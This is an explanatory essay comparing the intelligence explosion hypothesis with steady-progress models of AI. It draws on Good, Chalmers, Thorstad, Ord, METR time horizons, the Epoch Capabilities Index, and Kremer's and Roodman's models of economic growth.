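# The intelligence explosion hypothesis weighed against steady-progress models of AI

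## What the hypothesis claims and what it is compared with

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the prediction that once AI can do the work of improving AI, progress will accelerate until machines far surpass any human. Better AI would speed up AI research, which would yield still better AI, and each improvement would bring the next one sooner. The main alternatives are steady-progress models, in which capability keeps growing at roughly the rate already measured, or that rate changes only slowly. Steady progress can still be fast, since something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years.

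Researchers call the loop recursive self-improvement. The phrase's meaning ranges from human engineers using an AI system to write code faster to AI systems picking the research questions, running the experiments and training their successors with no human in charge. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Anyone who claims that the loop has started should say how much humans still do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies report that AI already speeds up their own research, so the loop has started in the weak sense, where humans use AI to work faster.

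That leaves most of the dispute open. AI progress may have accelerated for reasons other than AI, since buying more chips would also speed it up. An acceleration that AI did cause might keep reinforcing itself or fade.

### Good's argument

The classic statement is the work of I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many people date to 1965, began with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself takes only a few lines:

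1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of every human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

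Everything up to the third line is close to true by definition. A machine that beats humans at all intellectual work also beats them at designing machines, since that is intellectual work. The step from there to the explosion is risky because the argument doesn't specify how much better each new machine is or how long each round of design takes. A machine that could improve on itself only slightly, once a decade, would still satisfy the third line. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and most of the later literature is about whether he was right to say so.

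### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which part to reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++, or superintelligence (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). Then:

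1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Every line also includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a decision not to try, or a ban.

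Chalmers argues that there will be AI because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and because the brain looks like a machine that engineers could in principle emulate. For the step to AI+, he relies on the method that produces AI being easy to extend. He notes that this isn't true of every method. Making a brain emulation more accurate doesn't make it cleverer, but people can usually improve a learning algorithm.

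Good's argument covers the step from AI+ to AI++, and Chalmers turns it into a proof by induction. The first AI+ exceeds its creator by some margin δ. If every system in the series can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the series never stops and eventually passes any given level of intelligence. The proof assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

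He also says the thesis might fail if a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would still build a better one, but intelligence would level off about 21% above the starting point, however many generations followed. With a constant 10% gain per generation, it would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations.

The premise that leads from AI+ to AI++ includes the claim about speed, but Good's reasoning doesn't support that claim. The induction shows that another generation will come, but not when. Chalmers leaves the words "soon after" out of his derivation, and to restore them he adds a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Someone could accept the whole induction, doubt the hardware premise, and expect superintelligence to take a very long time. Chalmers also defines "soon after"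 modestly, as within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed has passed every finite level. Infinite speed is physically impossible, but the example shows how a fixed amount of work per step can produce a runaway when the workers keep getting faster, even if they don't become more intelligent.

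### The parts of the hypothesis

Thorstad (2024) rejects the hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, for reasons discussed later under returns to research. His statement of the hypothesis is still the most useful one because its defenders have to take a position on each of several points.

The hypothesis concerns growth in the general intelligence of artificial agents. Some people doubt that general intelligence exists as a single quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a correlation between that capacity and the abilities people care about, such as doing science. Whether the correlation holds is an empirical question for each ability.

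Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years would take twenty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, which Thorstad quotes, is instead hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the level reached. Its first doubling takes seven and a half months, but by month 17.9 intelligence has already passed a thousand times its starting level, and the curve diverges at month 18. An explosion doesn't strictly require infinite growth, though. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a neglected class of growth curves that outgrow any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time.

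The hypothesis also requires growth to keep accelerating for more than a few years. Many things accelerate only for a while. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 extrapolated the curve to an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that population will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The last part of the hypothesis concerns how intelligent the machines would become. Thorstad finds that most advocates have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Two authors he quotes set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent.

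Other people use the same name for much weaker claims. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers asked about a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development, which could make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely. A researcher could be one of that 53% and agree with Thorstad without contradiction, because a tenfold speed-up that lasts four years and then fades fits the survey's wording but not his. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the stronger meaning of a rise in intelligence that feeds on itself and continues far past human level.

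### What forecasters measure

Nobody can measure general intelligence in machines directly, so forecasters use stand-ins. The basic one is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Good models then all score near the top, and the benchmark is no longer useful for telling them apart.

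Scores rise for at least two reasons. Developers use more training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a model learns. They also make algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. A software intelligence explosion would come from algorithmic progress alone, with a fixed stock of chips.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around saturation. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that took several of the tests to work out which tests are harder. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

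expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. A program estimates all the Cs, Ds and slopes at once from the table of scores, without using release dates or compute.

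The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is relative to those two. The meaningful measure is the slope over time. If the best score rises by more points per year than it used to, progress on these benchmarks has sped up. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can tune their models to popular tests, which would inflate the scores.

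The other measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

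People often misread this number. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes its tasks much faster than a human would, rather than working alone for two hours, and it can't do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the measure writes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, and that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over.

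According to the same note, a machine as generally capable as a human would arguably have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. If so, AI's approach to human reliability would by itself make the horizon grow faster than exponentially at some stage. An upward bend in the curve is therefore weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks.

### Four rival predictions

**Runaway growth** is the intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI, which enlarges it again. Doubling times should keep shrinking over the next few years. In the software version, they would keep shrinking even if companies stopped adding chips and human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI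 able to replace human research labour will compress decades of scientific development into years or months.

**Temporary acceleration** begins the same way, with AI speeding up research and doubling times falling. The effect then fades because further improvements get harder faster than the researchers get more productive, and because work that AI can't yet do becomes the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, because of this bottleneck, making automated researchers cheaper to run eventually stops helping unless AI also learns to do more of the tasks.

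**Steady exponential growth** predicts that the doubling time stays about where it is. On this view, AI may well be helping, but only enough to offset the rising difficulty of the problems. Extrapolating the long-run METR trend of one doubling every six to seven months gives a forecast of this type, with AI reaching tasks of one working month in 2030.

**Slowdown** predicts longer doubling times as money, chips or good ideas run short. METR reports no sign of this in its time-horizon data, but warns that the early part of a levelling-off curve looks like an exponential, so the lack of a sign is only weak evidence against a slowdown.

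As a made-up example, suppose some measure of capability now doubles every six months. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before under runaway growth, and 10% more under slowdown. Under temporary acceleration, successive doublings take 6, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 6 months, and all later ones take 6.

| Prediction | Doublings after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway growth | 2.1 | 8.7 | no finite number |
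| Temporary acceleration | 2.3 | 7 | 11 |
| Steady exponential growth | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Slowdown | 1.9 | 4.9 | 7.3 |

After a year the four predictions are almost indistinguishable, and the one in which acceleration later fades is slightly ahead of the one in which it doesn't. Real measurements have error bars much wider than these gaps. The predictions differ substantially by the third year and radically by the fifth, although real limits would take effect before growth became infinite.

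### Date and speed

Takeoff is the period between AI that can do most AI research and AI far beyond human ability. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it begins. Chalmers separates the two, using "before long" for the date and "soon after" for the speed. In 2010 he thought human-level AI within three decades would be surprising, but he still took seriously a quick step from there to superintelligence. A slow takeoff, equally, could begin tomorrow. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but considers a slow ramp-up more likely, with AI gradually becoming useful for AI research.

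Failed forecasts of when an intelligence explosion will happen are poor evidence about how fast it would be. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. Both were wrong about the date, but that doesn't show how fast things would move once such a machine existed.

In forecasting models, the arrival date depends on the shape of the curve leading up to it. METR's note mentions a model from the AI Futures forecasting group in which changing one parameter, how quickly each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, can move the arrival of a fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050. There is little data for setting that parameter.

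### Weighing the evidence

Since no single observation will settle which prediction is right, a forecaster needs a rule for partial evidence. Bayes' rule is the standard one, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one hypothesis is than another before a new observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after taking the observation into account.

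Suppose it rains on 20% of days, so the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4. Dark clouds appear on the morning of 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. When there are dark clouds, the posterior odds are therefore 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The clouds triple the odds of rain, but rain is still less likely than not. Then a neighbour walks past with an umbrella. If he took it because he saw the same clouds, his umbrella adds almost no evidence, and multiplying the odds by 3 again would be a mistake.

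With four hypotheses, we multiply each prior probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In the invented example above, two doublings in the first year would barely change anyone's probabilities, because all four predictions for that year were close to two.

Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. Good was a Bayesian, and Gizmodo recounts that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could change his mind. Thorstad thinks the growth claims in the singularity hypothesis are implausible enough to need extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, that is a low prior, which a large enough likelihood ratio can still overcome.

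## Exponential, faster-than-exponential and hyperbolic growth

The rival predictions disagree about what happens to the growth rate of AI capability as capability rises. One equation covers most of the possibilities:

dA/dt = g × A^(1+e)

Here A is some measure of capability, equal to 1 at the start, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant g is the growth rate at the start. The exponent e (not the 2.718 of natural logarithms) controls how the growth rate changes as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate at any moment, g × A^e.

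If e is zero, the growth rate stays at g, so growth is exponential, A = exp(gt), and every doubling takes the same time. If e is negative, the growth rate falls as A rises, and at e = −1 capability rises along a straight line. If e is positive, the growth rate rises with A, and growth is hyperbolic. In the runaway case of the earlier invented example, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, which gives an e of about 0.15. The slowdown case has an e of about −0.14. The temporary acceleration case has no single value, because e starts out positive and later drops. The value of e for AI research depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, a question I return to in the later discussion of research returns.

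### A worked example

Solving the equation for positive e takes three steps:

1. Divide by A^(1+e), to get A on one side and time on the other: A^(−1−e) dA = g dt.
2. Integrate, starting from A = 1 at time 0: (1 − A^(−e)) / e = g t.
3. Rearrange: A = (1 − e g t)^(−1/e).

As t approaches 1/(e g), the bracket shrinks to zero. Because the bracket is raised to a negative power, the formula's value grows to infinity. Mathematicians call this a singularity or a vertical asymptote.

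If g is 0.693 a year, the plain exponential doubles every year. Setting e to 0.2 adds a mild feedback, with the growth rate rising by only 15% each time capability doubles. The curve still diverges after 1 / (0.2 × 0.693) years, or about 7.2 years.

| Years | Exponential (e = 0) | Hyperbolic (e = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 57 |
| 5 | 32 | 367 |
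| 6 | 64 | about 7,400 |
| 7 | 128 | over 40 million |

The first doubling on the hyperbola takes a little over 11 months, and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. The total approaches 7.2 years but never exceeds it, however many doublings we include.

### Telling the curves apart

The table makes the comparison look easier than it is because it assumes that the forecaster knows g. A forecaster with only the first three years of hyperbolic data would look for the best-fitting exponential. One that doubles every 9.3 months comes within 10% of the starting value and all three yearly readings, so the forecaster would conclude that growth is exponential and a bit faster than people first thought. At year five, that exponential gives 81, while the hyperbola has reached 367.

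Real measurements are much noisier than 10%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon, by a rule of thumb explained below, so this interval covers nearly 1.4 doublings. The two curves in the table are only 0.9 doublings apart after three years. They take about 3.6 years to get 1.4 doublings apart, which is half the time to the divergence. Data on many models would reduce the error, but not knowing g would increase it. Three or four years therefore seems a reasonable guess at how long a forecaster would need to detect feedback this mild. Stronger feedback would show much sooner, since with e = 1 and the same g, the curve diverges in under a year and a half.

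Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to earlier scores and checking its predictions against later ones. On the measures where progress had sped up, several upward-bending curves predicted later scores well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

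In the equation above, any curve that outgrows every exponential also reaches infinity at a finite date. This is peculiar to using a power of A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026, Toby Ord of Oxford University uses the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function.

Increasing A by a small amount dA takes time dA / f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level upward gives the total time A takes to reach infinity. If this total is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote after that much time; otherwise it has none. For f(A) = g × A^(1+e) with positive e, the total is 1/(e g), as before. For f(A) = A × log(A), Ord shows that the total is infinite, even though this curve eventually overtakes every exponential.

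If the logarithm of capability, A, doubles each year, then A squares each year. Starting from 2, it grows to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The growth rate rises without limit, but A is finite on every date.

Ord suggests one way AI research could behave like this. If there are A researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log(A) because researchers learn a little from each other's work, their total contribution is proportional to A × log(A). He later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form for the same reason. Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, but he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

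Ord concedes that this zone is narrow, and that growth easily falls outside it if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate each other's work. The example still matters for interpreting data because it shows that a rising growth rate doesn't imply an asymptote. Suppose a measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. The measure would follow roughly exp(0.05 t²), with t in months, which stays finite at every t, although many people would call the first three months of growth hyperbolic.

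### The generation time

All these equations assume that improvement is continuous, with every tiny gain in capability immediately speeding up research. But AI is developed in rounds, in which developers design a model, train it, test it and use it to work on the next one. Whether growth can diverge depends on the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

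Write A(n) for capability after n rounds:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Suppose every round takes at least some minimum time T. Then at most t/T rounds have finished by any date t. A starts finite and each round adds a finite amount to it, so A is still finite at every date t, however steep f is.

The worked example changes a good deal under this rule. Let each round take six months, and let it add half a year's growth at the rate set by capability when the round began:

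A(n+1) = A(n) + 0.5 × 0.693 × A(n)^1.2

After three years A is 7.8, compared with 14.7 on the continuous curve. After seven and a half years, a few months past the date of the supposed singularity, A is about 1,560. Growth is still speeding up, since the first round raised capability by 35% and the fifteenth raised it by 128%. The doubling time has fallen from 14 months to 5, although no round took less than six months. A forecaster who tracked only the doubling time might expect an asymptote, which cannot occur here.

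A finite result is not very reassuring, because finite numbers can still be huge. If each round adds A², where A is current capability, then capability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four rounds and passes ten trillion in the sixth.

Growth has a true asymptote only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a year. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), their total length grows without limit and there is no asymptote. When the rounds do shorten quickly enough, the gain per round hardly matters, and Ord proves that adding the same fixed amount each time is enough to produce an asymptote.

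This explains why Solomonoff's speed explosion, whose rounds started at two years and kept halving, diverged after four years. Suppose instead that nobody can design and build a new generation of chips in less than three months. Speed then doubles five times in the first four years, a 32-fold gain instead of an infinite one. After that it doubles every three months, which is very fast but still exponential growth.

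Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI development contains improvement loops of different lengths. Replacing the method of printing circuits on chips takes decades, improving the main training run takes months, and rewriting the software scaffold around a finished model can take seconds. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes a model good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

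He sketches a plausible path on this basis. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until it flattens as capability nears some ceiling. On this path, feedback causes a real acceleration, which ends well before capability stops rising.

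Ord suggests that policymakers might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. These reports would be useful but not conclusive, because a generation time that has halved twice may not halve again. Any measurement over a limited range has the same problem. Whether a curve diverges depends on f at every level of capability, including levels no one has reached, and strong growth later can make up for weak growth now. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts increasing returns over some range as limited evidence for one.

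### What counts as steady

The equations so far do not specify what A measures. Growth in the same system can follow a different law depending on which measure is chosen.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, a difference of about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Epoch AI noticed much the same relation with METR's time horizon when it launched the ECI. If the rule holds, linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

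Suppose the best model's ECI rises by 15 points a year, starting from 140 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The pace and the starting horizon are invented. The last column is calculated from the ECI formula and the difficulty of ARC-AGI given earlier.

| Month | ECI | 80% time horizon | Expected ARC-AGI score (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 15 minutes | 25% |
| 4 | 145 | 30 minutes | 48% |
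| 8 | 150 | 1 hour | 72% |
| 12 | 155 | 2 hours | 88% |
| 16 | 160 | 4 hours | 95% |

The models gain ECI points at a constant rate. Measured in hours, their progress accelerates, from a gain of 15 minutes in the first four months to two hours in the last four. On the benchmark, it slows nearly to a stop. All three columns describe the same models, so whether progress is steady or accelerating depends on the scale used.

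Epoch AI built the ECI so that, in theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This follows from the index's statistical model, in which equal gains in ECI multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. On ARC-AGI, for example, five more points nearly triple the odds of success, whether the model starts out weak or strong. This is a sensible convention, but a trend that is straight on the ECI would curve under a different one. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the index is preferable to the logarithm of the time horizon because it draws on more, and more varied, data.

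Some direct evidence suggests that doublings of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human working time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If AI improved at a constant pace, its time horizon would appear to grow quickly through this range and then more slowly.

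The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with its newer tasks and 165 days with its older ones, on mostly overlapping sets of models. Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up in 2024 by 90% on the ECI and 40% on the time horizon. If five ECI points always corresponded to exactly one doubling of the time horizon, and both estimates covered the same models and dates, the two percentages would be equal. The rule of thumb works for rough conversions but not for precise claims about acceleration.

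Naam goes further and argues that neither scale describes real work. Using figures from inside the companies, he estimates the 80% horizon for actual research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant gap wouldn't change the growth law, because dividing every horizon by 33 doesn't change the doubling time. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. If so, capability on real tasks takes longer to double than the benchmarks suggest. His adjusted figures are rough and come from only two companies, but evidence of this kind could change which growth law a forecaster uses.

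The choice of scale can also support a sceptical conclusion. A writer on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, pointed out that the Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, while computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially. He argued that if designing better machines is like chess, exponential gains in intelligence would produce only linear gains in design ability. He modelled this by making the growth rate of intelligence proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. In this model, intelligence rises barely faster than a straight line, and there is no explosion.

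Diminishing returns of this kind are possible, but the chess graph is weaker evidence for them than it looks. As Ord notes, Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 100-point lead gives a player a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. So a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. To apply the chess results to machine design, a sceptic would have to establish whether Elo or the odds corresponds to the ability to speed up research, which the graph doesn't show.

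Some facts about growth stay the same when the scale changes. If a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does so on the same date, so people who disagree about whether to take logarithms can still agree about whether growth diverges. The generation time is even more robust to the choice of scale, because it is measured in days or months however anyone scores the models.

Steady progress towards a maximum can produce hyperbolic growth in a related measure. If an AI system makes errors in 4% of its working hours one year, then 3%, 2%, 1% and 0% in the following years, its average time between errors rises from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. This is an exact hyperbola, even though the error rate falls steadily. Ord compares such cases to the singularity that physicists once found at the edge of a black hole, which turned out to be a product of their coordinates.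 He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this measure, because an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on one range of tasks. A system could achieve that and still be poor at creative work or at learning from few examples.

### What a hyperbola can predict before it fails

Nothing physical becomes infinite, but growth can be faster than exponential without coming close to infinity. A growth rate can rise for years and then stop rising, and growth is faster than exponential throughout the rise. In an earlier post, the CITP writer wrongly ruled out faster-than-exponential growth altogether on the grounds that the growth rate of machine intelligence could not literally become infinite.

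Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. People who use hyperbolic models claim that a hyperbola fits some substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives. Exponential models also break down eventually. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until they run out of food, but biologists still find the model useful. Economists have fitted hyperbolas to long stretches of world output, with results covered in the next section.

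Under the hyperbolic model in the worked example, each doubling should take about 13% less time than the one before. Forecasters can check this prediction early. If doublings stop getting shorter, either the model was wrong or some limit has already taken effect.

The hyperbolic model also gives dates for finite levels. Capability reaches a thousand times its starting level after 5.4 years and a million times after 6.8 years, compared with ten and twenty years under the plain exponential. These dates barely depend on where capability's ceiling is, as long as it is well above the level in question. If capability could never exceed a million times its starting level, it would still reach the thousandfold mark after roughly five and a half years. By contrast, the date of divergence, 7.2 years, is best taken as the latest date by which something outside the model must have slowed growth.

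How useful the hyperbolic model is depends heavily on where the ceiling lies. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above today's systems, the hyperbola could fit for only a few years and still describe most of the growth. If it is only ten times above them, the hyperbola and the exponential will both stop fitting before anyone can tell them apart. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data, and warns that progress might stall below all of them because of flaws in the AI that started the process.

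The shape of the curve also doesn't determine how dangerous the speed would be. Ord describes AI that makes research ten times faster and then never speeds it up again. The curve would keep its earlier shape, with no asymptote or runaway growth, but society would get a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

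## What the history of economic growth suggests

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the first doublings of the human economy probably took thousands of years. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion argue that AI could make growth accelerate again. Economic output isn't the same as AI capability, but the economic record covers thousands of years, and the usual explanation for the past acceleration is a feedback loop much like Good's, with people in place of machines.

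### More people, more ideas

The best-known model of the loop, from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), combines two older ideas. The first is Thomas Malthus's view that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, so better technology leads to more people but not richer ones. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people come up with twice as many inventions. Ideas are also non-rival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so a single invention can raise output everywhere.

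The model takes four steps:

1. Output is A × p^α, where A is technology and p is population. Land is fixed, so extra farmers add less and less, and α is below 1.
2. Population adjusts until output per person, A × p^(α−1), equals subsistence. Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.
3. Technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is the inventiveness of one person.
4. Population therefore grows at the rate g × p / (1−α).

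The growth rate is proportional to the level, which is the hyperbolic equation of the previous section with e = 1. Kremer's population figures fit this fairly well until the late twentieth century:

| Year | World population | Annual growth rate in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
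| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

From 10,000 BC to 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold.

Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with each other. Those that started with more people had faster growth in both technology and population. This comparison doesn't rely on the shape of a single world curve, although history offers only a handful of such societies. The prediction doesn't apply to countries in contact, because even a small country like Belgium can use inventions from everywhere.

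The loop can continue even if inventing things gets somewhat harder. In Kremer's model, if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, e falls from 1 to about two-thirds, and growth still accelerates. The next section examines how quickly ideas get harder to find.

### A curve through 12,000 years of output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a hyperbolic model to world output instead of population. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. His preferred series starts in 10,000 BC with an output of $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 in 1990 dollars, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Informally, the equation is:

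growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is output, s measures how strongly investment raises growth, δ is mostly depreciation, and B plays the same role as e. The model's main innovation is its random shocks. A plague that delays one invention also delays whatever people would have built on it, so a shock can move the date of an economic takeoff by centuries. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories instead of one curve.

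Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. When the model is simulated from 2019 output, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the runs, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the median date a 95% range of plus or minus 16 years, assuming the equation is right. The date also depends on the data. With figures going back a million years, the median is 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the series after 1950 uses one figure per decade or one per year. With world population alone, it is 2175. The model fits output per person so badly that its median history explodes by 6600 BC.

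Other extrapolations have produced similar dates. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, got 2052, plus or minus 10 years. But the historical figures all come from a few overlapping sources, so these results don't confirm each other much. Extrapolating from shorter periods also gives very different dates. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth from about AD 1 to 500 points to a divergence between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 points to around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 points to the late twentieth century.

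Roodman also tested his model by fitting it only to data before a given date and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was a sharper break than the model predicted. The four figures since 1990 were all lower than it predicted.

The recent shortfall greatly affects the projected date of divergence. By the earlier formula, a smooth hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55 that diverges in 2047, 28 years after 2019, would already have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 was under 4% a year. A hyperbola with the same exponent that starts from the actual rate diverges around 2070. This calculation ignores the random shocks, but it suggests that the 2047 date depends heavily on growth returning to a trend it has been below for decades.

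### Why the loop broke

As countries got richer, families got smaller, a change called the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s. The 1960 paper that extrapolated population to infinity gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. The subtitle of Slate Star Codex's *1960* calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after the paper was published, and has since halved.

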